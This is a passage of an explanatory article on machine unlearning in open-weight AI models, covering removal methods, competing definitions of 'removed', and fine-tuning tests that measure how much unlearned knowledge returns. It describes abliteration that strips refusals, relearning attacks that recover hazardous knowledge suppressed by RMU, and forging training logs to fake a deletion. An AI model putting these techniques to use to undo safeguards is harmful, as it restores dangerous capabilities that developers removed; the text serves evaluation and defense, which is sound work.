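# Unlearning in Open-Weight AI Models: What Downstream Fine-Tuning Can Recover

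## Unlearning, open weights and downstream fine-tuning

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something an AI model learned in training, such as one person's records, a copyrighted novel, a painter's style or a body of dangerous knowledge. Developers want to do this without retraining the model from scratch or damaging its other abilities.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, and Llama, Meta's family of language models. People often loosely call such models open-source, although many developers keep the training data private. A downstream user is anyone who obtains the parameters and adapts them, with or without bad intent. Downstream users usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of new data. Fine-tuning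 often brings back material that unlearning had removed.

### Weights, and what fine-tuning does to them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by, arranged in large tables called matrices. A big model has many billions of them. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares the weights to the knobs and dials of a machine.

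Training sets a language model's weights, which start at random values. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text and gets the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It then computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next. The program uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, and moves all of them slightly that way. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that models acquire most of their core knowledge in this long first phase, called pretraining, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

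Unlearning is difficult partly because training does not store each fact in a separate place. Training on a sentence about the capital of France slightly adjusts many weights that the model also uses for French grammar and the names of other capitals. Deleting the sentence from the training data afterwards does not change those weights, and the model has no entry for "Paris" that a developer could find and erase.

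Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn a different task in the same way. The training program adds noise to a picture and the model learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts the noise it predicts, guided at each step by the user's prompt.

Full fine-tuning resumes training on new data, and every weight may move. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper variant. It freezes an original matrix $W$ and adds to it the product of two thin ones:

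$$W' = W + BA$$

Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has only 8 columns and $A$ only 8 rows, the two together hold 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many, and training adjusts only those. The result is a small file called an adapter, which a user can share separately and load alongside the original model, or add into $W$ permanently. Training the adapter does not change $W$, so whatever $W$ still holds of the material that unlearning was meant to remove remains there, and a small addition may be enough to bring it out.

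### Why developers remove things, and why they rarely retrain

Privacy law supplied the first reason for unlearning. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, lets people demand erasure when their data are no longer necessary, when a company processed them unlawfully or when they withdraw consent, according to the summary in *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025). California and Japan also have relevant privacy laws. Copyright is another reason, and the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming that they had trained models on its articles. People may also object to image generators that can draw them on request or, if they are painters, imitate their style. With dangerous knowledge, nobody files a request, and the developer decides that the public should not have a model with, say, expert knowledge of pathogens.

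A deletion request covers particular records, but dangerous knowledge can't be listed this way because a model can assemble it from textbooks and papers that are individually harmless. *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (Liu, Dou et al., 2024) gives the example of a language model trained on bank data that completes a customer's name with that customer's income. People would want the model not to reveal the figure for any prompt, including a direct question or a vague request for the income of someone the model "knows". The forget set is therefore the data or the knowledge to remove, depending on the case, and the retain set is what the model must keep. There are several competing definitions of "removed", and choosing which one applies is a separate decision.

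In the simplest case the forget set $D_f$ is part of the training data $D$, and the retain set $D_r$ is the rest. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations and Prospects of Machine Unlearning for Generative AI*, write the original model and the ideal one as

$$\theta_0 = \arg\min_\theta\, E_{x\sim D}\,[L(\theta,x)], \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\, E_{x\sim D_r}\,[L(\theta,x)]$$

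Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and $L$ for the loss. The second model, $\theta^*$, is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. It is the standard of comparison for everything else, but developers seldom have one. To remove one customer's records this way, they would have to repeat the entire training run, and again for the next customer. Liu and colleagues say the cost is often prohibitive. Zhou and colleagues point out another obstacle, which is that the original data may be confidential, scattered among several owners, or lost.

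Practical methods therefore start from $\theta_0$ and adjust it until its outputs resemble those of $\theta^*$. The result is called an unlearned model, whether or not the procedure worked.

### The standard methods

Gradient ascent is the oldest idea and the most direct. It runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, so that the weights move to make the forget text less likely. With $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$, the quantity to minimize is

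$$L_{\text{GA}} = E_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$$

This objective has no minimum because the log-probability of the text can fall without limit. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after the text has become improbable, which wrecks the model's other abilities. To limit this, most users of the method add a second term, $\lambda L_r$, which penalizes damage on the retain set. $L_r$ can be the ordinary training loss on that set, or a measure of how far the model's predictions there have drifted from the original model's.

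Negative preference optimization, or NPO, changes the forgetting term itself. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_0$, by way of the ratio $r = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)$, which starts at 1 and falls as the model forgets. In its simplest form the loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, E_{D_f}\,[\log(1 + r^{\beta})]$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. Once the model finds the forget text much less likely than the frozen copy does, $r$ is tiny and the loss close to zero, which is as low as it can go, so the push dies away. Ren and colleagues cite a proof that NPO drifts towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

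Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the inside of the model. Between input and output, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, its hidden representation $h(x)$. RMU trains the model so that, at a chosen layer, text from the forget set yields a fixed random vector $u$, scaled up by a constant $c$, while other text yields what it always did:

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = E_{x\sim D_f}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\, E_{x\sim D_r}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\rVert^2$$

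Later layers then receive meaningless input whenever the forbidden subject comes up. Ren and colleagues class RMU as suppression, meaning that it blocks the use of knowledge that the weights may still encode. They class gradient ascent and NPO as methods intended to remove knowledge, but they also review findings that many such methods may only suppress it in practice.

Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to remove its knowledge of the Harry Potter books. In the samples that Zhou and colleagues reprint, the original model's output lists Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger as Harry's two best friends, while the fine-tuned model's output lists a talking cat and a dragon, and describes Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director. Zhou and colleagues ask whether this is forgetting or lying. It is hard to tell from the answers alone what has happened to the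 weights.

For image generators the corresponding task is concept erasure, aimed at an object, a style, a person or a type of content. Two methods by Gandikota and colleagues serve as standard points of comparison. ESD (erased Stable Diffusion) fine-tunes the noise predictor. Write $\epsilon_0(x_t,c)$ for the original model's noise prediction on a half-finished picture $x_t$ with concept $c$ in the prompt, and $\epsilon_0(x_t)$ for its prediction with no prompt. The difference between the two is the pull that the concept exerts on the picture, and ESD trains the new model to go the opposite way, with a strength $\eta$:

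$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) \;\rightarrow\; \epsilon_0(x_t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_0(x_t,c) - \epsilon_0(x_t)]$$

UCE (unified concept editing) needs no training loop. It edits the matrices through which the prompt enters the picture-making network, the so-called cross-attention layers, and finds the new matrix $W$ in one calculation by minimizing

$$\sum_{i\in \text{erase}} \lVert W c_i - v_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\in \text{keep}} \lVert W c_j - W_0 c_j\rVert^2$$

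Each $c$ is the numerical form of a word or phrase, $W_0$ is the old matrix, and $v_i$ is the old matrix's output for some harmless substitute. After the edit, "Van Gogh" might affect the picture the way "painting" does. The rest of the network does not change, including the parts that turn noise into brushstrokes. Either approach can also damage neighbouring concepts. Zhou and colleagues warn that erasing Van Gogh's style may affect Monet's.

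Researchers test unlearning methods for language models on a few shared benchmarks. TOFU consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A researcher first fine-tunes a model on all of them and then tries to remove some. Because the authors appear nowhere else, producing a reference model that never saw the removed material takes only another short fine-tuning run. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. MMLU checks what the model has retained, using multiple-choice questions on 57 school, university and professional subjects. Both offer four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. The usual evidence of success is a WMDP score near that level and an MMLU score close to the original, both measured before anyone trains the released model further.

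### A hosted model and a released one

A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface, so the developer can add safeguards outside the weights. A filter can screen inputs and outputs, and may well catch a passage that unlearning missed. The developer can also monitor for misuse and require customers to identify themselves. It can refuse to offer fine-tuning, or offer it as a service and inspect the data that customers submit. This inspection is imperfect, and Casper and colleagues note that several demonstrations of tampering used such services.

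A company that hosts a model can also reverse an update. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. If OpenAI stopped distributing that model, existing copies would still work.

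A developer who releases weights gives up all of these controls. It can ship a filter with the model, but users do not have to run it. It cannot see who fine-tunes the model or on what data. If a valid deletion request arrives after release, a corrected version will reach only those who choose to download it. For a host, suppression plus a filter may be an adequate answer to many complaints, because its users get only outputs. In a released model, the protection has to be in the weights themselves. However, outsiders can inspect a released model and test a claim of removal for themselves, which they can hardly do through a chat window.

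### How many people change the weights

Modifying open models is common. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, published a report at the end of November 2026. According to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the platform now holds over 3 million public models, and users have built more than 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. In March, Hugging Face (2026) put the Qwen figure at over 113,000, counting merged models and other adaptations as well as fine-tunes. Constellation Research quotes a summer report from the platform that gives a rate of roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day.

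Most of these models have few users. Hugging Face found that about half of all models on the site had fewer than 200 downloads, but some intermediaries reach many people. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) describes a new layer of organizations that fine-tune, compress and repackage the major models, so a user may well be running a version that the original developer has never seen. Nothing suggests that most of this work is hostile, but fine-tuning can bring back unlearned material even when the new training data does not contain it.

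A smaller group sets out to undo what the developer did. One method, abliteration, alters the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", meaning that someone had removed their safeguards. Michigan Public reports about 600 abliterated models for 2024.

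Those 6,500 models establish that thousands of altered models are in circulation and that developers must expect their own to be altered in the same way, but they are not 6,500 failures of unlearning. A model that refuses to answer still has the knowledge, and removing the refusal exposes it. Recovering removed data means getting back something the developer tried to take out of the weights. If the removal had worked, an abliterated copy would respond willingly but get the answer wrong. The distinction blurs for some methods called unlearning, which, Ren and colleagues note, merely train the model to say "I don't know" about the forget set. Because that response is a form of refusal, a change aimed at refusals might well undo it.

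## Decide what "removed" will mean

A developer who says it has removed a customer's phone number from a model may be describing the model's answers, its weights, or the work needed to recover the number. Researchers use four formal standards for removal, two of which apply to the weights. A model can meet one standard and fail the others, so a claim of removal means little unless the developer names the standard.

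$A$ is the training procedure and $U$ is the unlearning procedure, so $A(D)$ is the original model and $A(D_r)$ is the retrained reference. Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the data, so $A(D_r)$ is a distribution over possible models.

### Outputs that match the reference's

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, give the field's usual aim as $U(A(D), D, D_f) \simeq A(D_r)$, which leaves open what has to be alike. For someone who judges a model by its answers, it is the probabilities of those answers:

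$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_r(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_u(\cdot\mid x)\big) \le \kappa \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

Here $\pi_r$ and $\pi_u$ are the probabilities that the reference and the unlearned model give to each possible answer, and $\kappa$ is a small tolerance. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the gap between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they agree. Under this definition, a user who can only send prompts will get almost nothing from the unlearned model that they would not also get from the reference.

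Matching the reference does not mean answering wrongly. Suppose a developer removes one article about Paris. A model trained on everything else will still name Paris as the capital of France, and the unlearned model should do the same. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, point out that this kind of removal covers only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set. They cite a memorization score, due to Feldman, that measures this for a single example with question $x_i$ and answer $y_i$:

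$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = P_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; P_{f\sim A(D\setminus i)}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

For the Paris article, both probabilities might be 0.99, so there is nothing to remove. For an account number that appears in only one record, they might be 0.9 and 0. A model fails this standard if it recites the account number or if it can no longer name the French capital.

In practice nobody can try every prompt, and the standard does not cover the weights at all.

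### Weights that no test can tell from the reference's

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, set a much higher bar. For every set $T$ of possible weights, they require

$$P[U(A(D),D,D_f)\in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[A(D_r)\in T]+\delta$$

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. The number $\varepsilon$ limits how far the two probabilities can differ, and $\delta$ allows for a small chance that the limit fails. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105.

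The definition is strong because it applies to "every set" of weights. Let $T$ be the set of all weights from which a particular fine-tuning run recovers the deleted text. If that run succeeds on 1% of reference models, it succeeds on at most about 1.1% of unlearned ones, plus $\delta$. The same guarantee holds for any other way of examining the weights, including methods not yet invented. Strong unlearning is removal that holds even when someone can inspect or retrain the weights, not just read the outputs.

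A model can be very close to the reference and still show that a removed example was used in training. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which each training example has its own weight, which stays at zero unless the example was in the training data. A procedure that shrinks this weight from 2 to 0.001 produces a model very near the reference, but anyone who sees that the weight isn't zero can tell that the example was used. Their own method removes most of the example's influence with one large correction, calculated from the curvature of the loss, and hides the rest with random noise added to the loss during training.

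The proof requires a loss with a single lowest point, which large neural networks do not have. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) describes such certificates as impractical for language models. Training in several stages, which is normal for these models, adds another problem. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves, for simple linear models trained in two stages, that a method that uses only the forget set cannot in general reach the retrained reference.

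Retraining from scratch meets the standard with $\varepsilon = 0$. A developer can reduce the computation needed by planning ahead, for instance by splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each, and later retraining only the affected model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that nobody can add this setup to a model already trained in the ordinary way, such as Llama 3 405B.

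### No information in the weights

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, do without a reference model. They take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. Now imagine that it had been 1949, and that every training document had given that year instead. If unlearning has removed the fact, the final weights should not be predictably different in the two cases, although chance in training will still make them vary. With $Y$ for the answer and $\theta$ for the weights before unlearning, the condition is

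$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

$I$ is mutual information, the amount by which seeing the weights reduces someone's uncertainty about $Y$. If the two years are equally likely, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit, and when the mutual information is zero, the best guess from the weights is right half the time.

Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone can tell that the WHO is less than a million years old without having read about it, and no procedure could remove that knowledge without removing a great deal else.

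A model can meet either this condition or Guo and colleagues' without meeting the other. If ten documents in the retain set also give the WHO's founding year, the retrained reference has it too. An unlearned model indistinguishable from that reference passes Guo and colleagues' test but fails Deeb and Roger's. A model whose weights are all zero contains no information about the WHO, so it passes Deeb and Roger's test, but it fails Guo and colleagues' because it is nothing like the reference.

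Measuring the information is harder than defining it. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) compares the hidden representations of the original and unlearned models. It counts information about the target as unlearned if only the original model's representations carry it, and as residual if both models' representations do. But the weights can still hold information that seems absent from the representations. Deeb and Roger observe that probes, small classifiers trained to detect a fact in the hidden representations, do poorly on models treated with RMU, although cleverly worded prompts can still extract the knowledge.

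### A minimum recovery time

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, formalize the remaining standard, which concerns effort. An attack is a particular recipe for fine-tuning, with its data, step size and choice of weights to train. Its recovery time is the number of steps until the average loss on the removed material falls to some threshold $\kappa$:

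$$\tau(\theta;\text{attack})=\min\{t : E[L_f(\theta_t)]\le\kappa\}$$

A developer who guarantees tamper resistance for $B$ steps claims that $\tau \ge B$ for every attack in a stated family $F$. The guarantee holds only for that family. If it covers only one step size, it does not apply to a downstream user who picks another. Even a long recovery time does not establish that the material is gone, because it may only be hard to recover.

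### A secret that survives, and an ability that returns at once

Rosati and colleagues use two tiny models to show that information and recovery time are separate matters. One of them has a single weight $\theta$, which is also its output. The secret $Y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, with equal chance. Each training step moves $\theta$ a fixed fraction of the way towards a target. Take 50 steps and a fraction of 0.1, start from zero, and let the target be $Y$ at the first step and 0 at the other 49. The first step brings the weight to $0.1\,Y$ and each later one multiplies it by 0.9, so that

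$$\theta_{50}=0.1\times 0.9^{49}\times Y\approx 0.0006\,Y$$

The output is practically zero, as if the model had never been trained on the secret, but anyone who inspects the weight can recover the secret with certainty from its sign.

Fine-tuning on $Y$ can then restore the behaviour. The table uses their formulas, with steps of the same size. The behaviour counts as recovered when the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-Y)^2$ is 0.1 or less.

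| When the secret appears in training | Final weight | Loss on the secret | Information about it | Steps to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | ±0.0006 | 0.499 | 1 bit | 8 |
| Last step | ±0.1 | 0.405 | 1 bit | 7 |
| Never | 0 | 0.500 | 0 bits | 8 |

The model that learned the secret first and then drifted away from it takes exactly as long to recover as the one that never had it. An evaluator who checked only outputs and recovery time would pass it. (Whoever runs this fine-tuning must already know $Y$, since $Y$ is the target. A person who wanted to find it out would skip the training and read the sign.)

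The example proves that a secret can survive intact in a model with clean outputs and a normal recovery time. It does not show that anyone could find such a trace among billions of weights. The result also depends on the weight being exact, as Rosati and colleagues acknowledge. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 were added, the sign would match $Y$ only about 52% of the time. Guo and colleagues use noise on the same principle.

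Their opposite case has no information and almost no delay. The input $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the task is to repeat it, so the right answer is $Y=X$. The model outputs $aX$, and its developer releases it with $a=0$. Its output is then 0 for every input and contains no information about the right answer. The loss is $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$, whose slope at $a=0$ is $-1$, so one training step of size 1 takes $a$ to 1 and the loss to zero. The input already contained everything needed for the task, and training only had to connect it to the output. Zero information in the output therefore cannot, by itself, guarantee that recovery will take more than one step.

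In a slight variation of this example, the same attack can fail completely. If the output is $abX$, then $(a,b)=(0,1)$ and $(a,b)=(0,0)$ both give zero for every input. Fine-tuning restores the ability in one step from $(0,1)$, but it never changes the parameters from $(0,0)$ because the slope is zero in both directions. An attacker could get past this by changing $b$ by hand. Recovery by fine-tuning can therefore take one step for one model and never happen for another, even when their outputs and the information they contain are identical.

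Real models resemble the fast case in that they start any new task with a great deal of general ability. A language model with no trace of any bread recipe can still read, count and follow instructions, and might need only a few recipes to become useful to a baker. Removing information may well slow an attack, but Rosati and colleagues conclude that a guarantee needs further assumptions about how the attack proceeds. In experiments on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, they changed the speed of recovery by rescaling weights in a way that left the model's outputs unchanged.

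### Whether weights can prove a removal

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a model's weights cannot show whether it has unlearned data, because different data can produce the same weights. Each training step depends only on an average over a small batch, and many different batches have nearly the same average.

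Suppose Alice asks a company to delete her record. The company leaves the model unchanged and edits its training log, replacing each batch that contains her record with one that doesn't but would have moved the weights in nearly the same way. An auditor who recomputes each step finds that the log leads to the released model, and Alice's record appears nowhere in the log. If "removed" means only that the weights could have come from training without her record, the company has complied. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They tried it on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, drawing random batches and keeping the closest match. With batches of 1,000 images, the mismatch per step was about $10^{-6}$, not counting hardware noise. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, and that the owner has to let outsiders audit that procedure.

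Some later work disputes how practical forging is. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the rounding differences from honestly repeating a training step. Existing forging methods often produced mismatches several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who sets the tolerance properly would catch them. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that suitable substitutes are extremely rare. Under their assumptions, the volume of data points that reproduce a given update to within $\epsilon$ shrinks like $\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the data and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. If $d-r$ is 8 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the volume is $10^{-8}$, up to a constant. A forger would need very odd data, which statistical tests could pick out. These results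 help an auditor who has the training log, but not a downstream user who has only the weights.

Deeb and Roger's definition provides a better reply. Forging doesn't change the weights, so they still contain whatever they contained about Alice. If her record had been different, the weights would have been different too, and the company would have picked other substitutes to match them. Forging therefore doesn't change the mutual information between her record and the weights, and under this definition it correctly counts as no removal. Forging is a problem only for the weaker idea that a model counts as unlearned if it could have come from other data.

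Thudi and colleagues are still right that the weights alone can't prove the data was removed. Guo and colleagues' standard and Deeb and Roger's both concern how the weights would vary over many training runs or many possible answers, and a released file is a single draw. Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods offer rigorous guarantees about the model, but somebody must check that the owner ran the certified method. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes to do this with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets the owner show that a computation took place without revealing the data.

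Refuting a claim of removal is easier than confirming it. Deeb and Roger fine-tune an unlearned model on some of the removed facts, then test it on others that can't be inferred from those. If accuracy is high, the weights must have still contained the tested facts. If accuracy is near chance, the weights probably contain little of the information, but another attack might recover more. An outsider who has only the weights can therefore show that a removal failed, but has to rely on the developer's account of the procedure for evidence that it worked.

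### Whether removing data prevents similar outputs

Bogen and colleagues, a group from machine learning, law and policy, argue that even a perfect removal may not deliver what people want from it, because a model generalizes beyond the examples it has seen. Their best example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but they include people's own photographs in which Mickey appears, for example from Disney World, and the prompt "Mickey Mouse" produces a recognizable Mickey.

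They make the same point about text. A model trained without a particular phone number could still produce it, since it has seen many others. A model trained without one person's medical data could infer that person's state of health from data on similar people if a user enters the person's age and address. A user can also paste the removed material into the prompt, and the model will then work with it as if it had never been removed.

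A developer who wants a model to forget Spiderman could put every official image in the forget set, but photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes would remain. Widening the forget set to everything related to comics, spiders, and the colours red and blue would remove Spiderman but ruin the model.

Triantafillou, who also co-wrote that paper, gives the best reply to the Mickey example in later work with other co-authors. They separate two tasks that have shared one name. "Untraining" removes the effect of a given set of examples $S$, and its reference is $A(D\setminus S)$. "Unlearning", in their proposed usage, removes a whole concept or behaviour of which $S$ is only a sample, and its reference is $A(D\setminus S^{\text{full}})$, where $S^{\text{full}}$ contains every example of the concept in the training data. The holiday photographs belong to $S^{\text{full}}$, so CommonCanvas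 shows what happens when the forget set is smaller than the concept. It does not show that removing the whole concept would fail.

This answer works better for the example than for the general worry. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that in practice nobody may be able to list $S^{\text{full}}$, and that a handful of examples does not determine the boundaries of a concept. A model that had never seen Mickey might also draw something close to him from a good description. *Position* (2026), which argues that people overuse the term "machine unlearning", accepts the drawbacks of a strict definition. Under that definition, a properly unlearned model has to lose any ability that came from the forget set, and a method designed to keep such an ability is suppression or editing, even if the method is useful.

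The phone number is a much weaker example than Mickey. A model with no information about Alice would guess her seven-digit number about once in ten million attempts, and the person asking could not tell which guess was right. Removing every record of such an arbitrary fact does prevent useful disclosure, unless the user supplies the fact. Bogen and colleagues' argument is strong for things a model can put together from general knowledge, such as a character, a face or a skill.

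### Which standard suits which purpose

For a private fact such as a phone number, "removed" should mean that the model retains zero information about it, because the number can't be guessed and the harm is that a stranger learns it. Recovery time is the wrong measure, since anyone who fine-tunes a model on the number already has it. Some people object less to what a model reveals than to a company using their data without consent. In that case, Bogen and colleagues think retraining without the records may be enough, even if the model can still draw inferences about the person. The standard that fits this objection is weights indistinguishable from the reference model's.

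With a memorized text, the target is the wording. US copyright protects a work's expression but not its facts or ideas, so a developer may let a model keep the facts of a news article while removing its sentences. Long passages are as hard to guess as phone numbers, so if a model reproduces a page word for word, the page was in the weights or in the prompt. For a released model, the standard should again be zero information about the wording, and the developer should expect outsiders to test it by fine-tuning on other passages from the same book. Short quotations that also appear in reviews are an exception, since a model retrained without the book would still learn them from the reviews.

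Zero information is a poor standard for removing a person's likeness, because a face is not one fact with a right answer, and a model that can draw people in general may produce something close to a particular person from a description. The sensible comparison is with the outputs of a reference model trained on data from which the developer has removed every picture of that person it can find. People will have to judge the results because, as Bogen and colleagues say of copyright, no programmable measure captures when two works are substantially similar. Anyone with photographs of the person can also teach the model the likeness again, so the developer should limit the claim to what the model draws without new pictures of them.

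When people can learn a dangerous skill from public sources, recovery time is the only measure left. The attacker can supply the training data, and the case of one-step recovery shows that removing information from a model does not guarantee any delay. Deeb and Roger object that recovery time lacks a reliable baseline. The number of steps an ability takes to return doesn't show whether the ability had been hidden or removed, and a method that only slows fine-tuning will look like removal. This is a sound objection to using recovery time as evidence of removal. It matters less for a public skill, because the developer wants to know how much work the attack takes, and a slower attack takes more work whatever the reason. The natural comparison is with the work needed to teach the skill to a similar model that never had it. Once recovery takes that much work, an attacker gains nothing by starting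 from the unlearned model.

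## Test a language model by fine-tuning it

In a relearning test, the tester fine-tunes an unlearned model and measures how much of the forget set returns. The model's answers before fine-tuning can't show whether information such as a phone number is still in its weights.

The crudest version of this test fine-tunes the model on the forget set itself. *BLADE* (2026), which proposes a new removal method, does this with TOFU's invented authors and reports that the fine-tuning weakens both BLADE and PDU, another recent method. But the same fine-tuning would teach the answers to a model that had never been trained on those authors, so nobody can tell from the result whether the answers survived in the weights or came from the test. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by fine-tuning on some facts and scoring the model on others.

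### The procedure

1. Collect independent facts that the original model gets right. A fact is independent if someone who knew everything else on the list, and everything else in the training data, still could not guess it. Deeb and Roger's list of twentieth-century events includes Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975 and the release of Pac-Man in 1980. Neither date helps with the other.
2. Write each fact both as a plain sentence and as a multiple-choice question. Unlearn with the sentences and test with the questions, since the aim is to remove the fact and not one way of phrasing it.
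3. Split the list at random into a training set T and a validation set V. Deeb and Roger cut theirs into five equal parts and use four as T.
4. Unlearn T and V together. Check that accuracy has fallen on both and has held up on the retain set.
5. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T only, with several step sizes, and keep the best result. A downstream user would do the same.
6. Measure accuracy on V. Then put the original model through the same fine-tuning for comparison, and repeat the whole test with another part of the list as V.

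An outsider checking a released model can start at the fifth step if they know some of the facts the unlearning was meant to remove. Deeb and Roger did this with a 7-billion-parameter model published by RMU's inventors and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

### Why independence matters

Fine-tuning on T teaches the model the facts in T. It also undoes whatever the removal did to block answers like those. If the removal blocked T and V in the same way, the facts in V come back too.

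Suppose the model dates Pac-Man correctly after training on Juan Carlos and several hundred other events. Let $Y$ be the right answer about Pac-Man and $\theta_u$ the unlearned weights. The tester has used only $\theta_u$ and T, and no amount of training can get more information about $Y$ out of those two than they held at the start, which was

$$I(Y;\theta_u,T)=I(Y;T)+I(Y;\theta_u\mid T)$$

The dates are independent, so the other dates carry no information about Pac-Man's, and the first term is practically zero. If accuracy on V is well above chance, the second term must be positive, so the weights still held some information about those answers after the removal.

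The argument fails if a model can infer facts in V from facts in T. For example, Franco died two days before Juan Carlos became king. If T includes the date of Franco's death and V includes the year of the coronation, a model that had truly lost the second date could work it out from the first and a general knowledge of Spanish history. Testers therefore have to remove duplicates and near-duplicates, which can eliminate most of the list. Deeb and Roger's filter kept 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and computer security, though they say it wrongly flagged most of the questions it rejected.

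A low score on V proves less, because if a method blocked each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might restore access only to the facts in T. To see how the test copes with such fine-grained hiding, Deeb and Roger built a model known to contain hidden facts. They taught it the birth years of invented people by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. Then they ran an unlearning method on the second half only, so the facts had to remain in the first. The retain set was other invented people's birth years, so the method had to block some birth years and spare others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the blocked birth years and 82% on the spared ones. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the blocked birth years to 83%. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the case is contrived, but the test did find facts known to be there.

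### The 2024 experiment

Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. Three of their lists covered knowledge from pretraining: dates of events, MMLU questions divided into groups that had little in common with each other, and the filtered WMDP questions. The removal methods were RMU, gradient difference (a form of gradient ascent that also trains on the retain set), and random incorrect answer, which trains the model on sentences that state the wrong options as fact. For each method, they chose a strength that reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%.

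From its answers, the model seemed to have forgotten a good deal after RMU or gradient difference, and less after training on wrong answers. Retraining on T then restored accuracy on V to at least 88% of the original model's for all three methods on all three lists.

The 5% limit does not seem to be the main reason so little was removed, although having to protect everything else could restrict what a method can remove. On the list of dates, Deeb and Roger turned RMU up until accuracy on the retain set had dropped to the guessing level of 25%, and retraining on T still recovered much of what the model had apparently forgotten. RMU had mostly damaged things other than the knowledge it was meant to remove.

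### Working out the recovery rate

Deeb and Roger define

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

The original model gets the same fine-tuning because training on T also gives practice in the question format, which could raise its score even without hidden facts.

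Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the test on the newer Llama-3.1-8B. On the list of dates, the original scored 68.4%. RMU brought this down to 33.0%, and retraining on T brought it back up to 64.3%. The recovery rate is 64.3/68.4, or 0.94. (They did not retrain the original on T, so its score may be a little low and the rate a little high.)

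This ratio has an awkward property. A model with nothing left in its weights still scores about 25% on these questions by guessing. Against an original at 64%, that gives a recovery rate of 25/64, or 0.39, for a perfect removal. Subtracting the guessing level $g$ from both scores fixes this:

$$\text{corrected rate}=\frac{a_u-g}{a_0-g}$$

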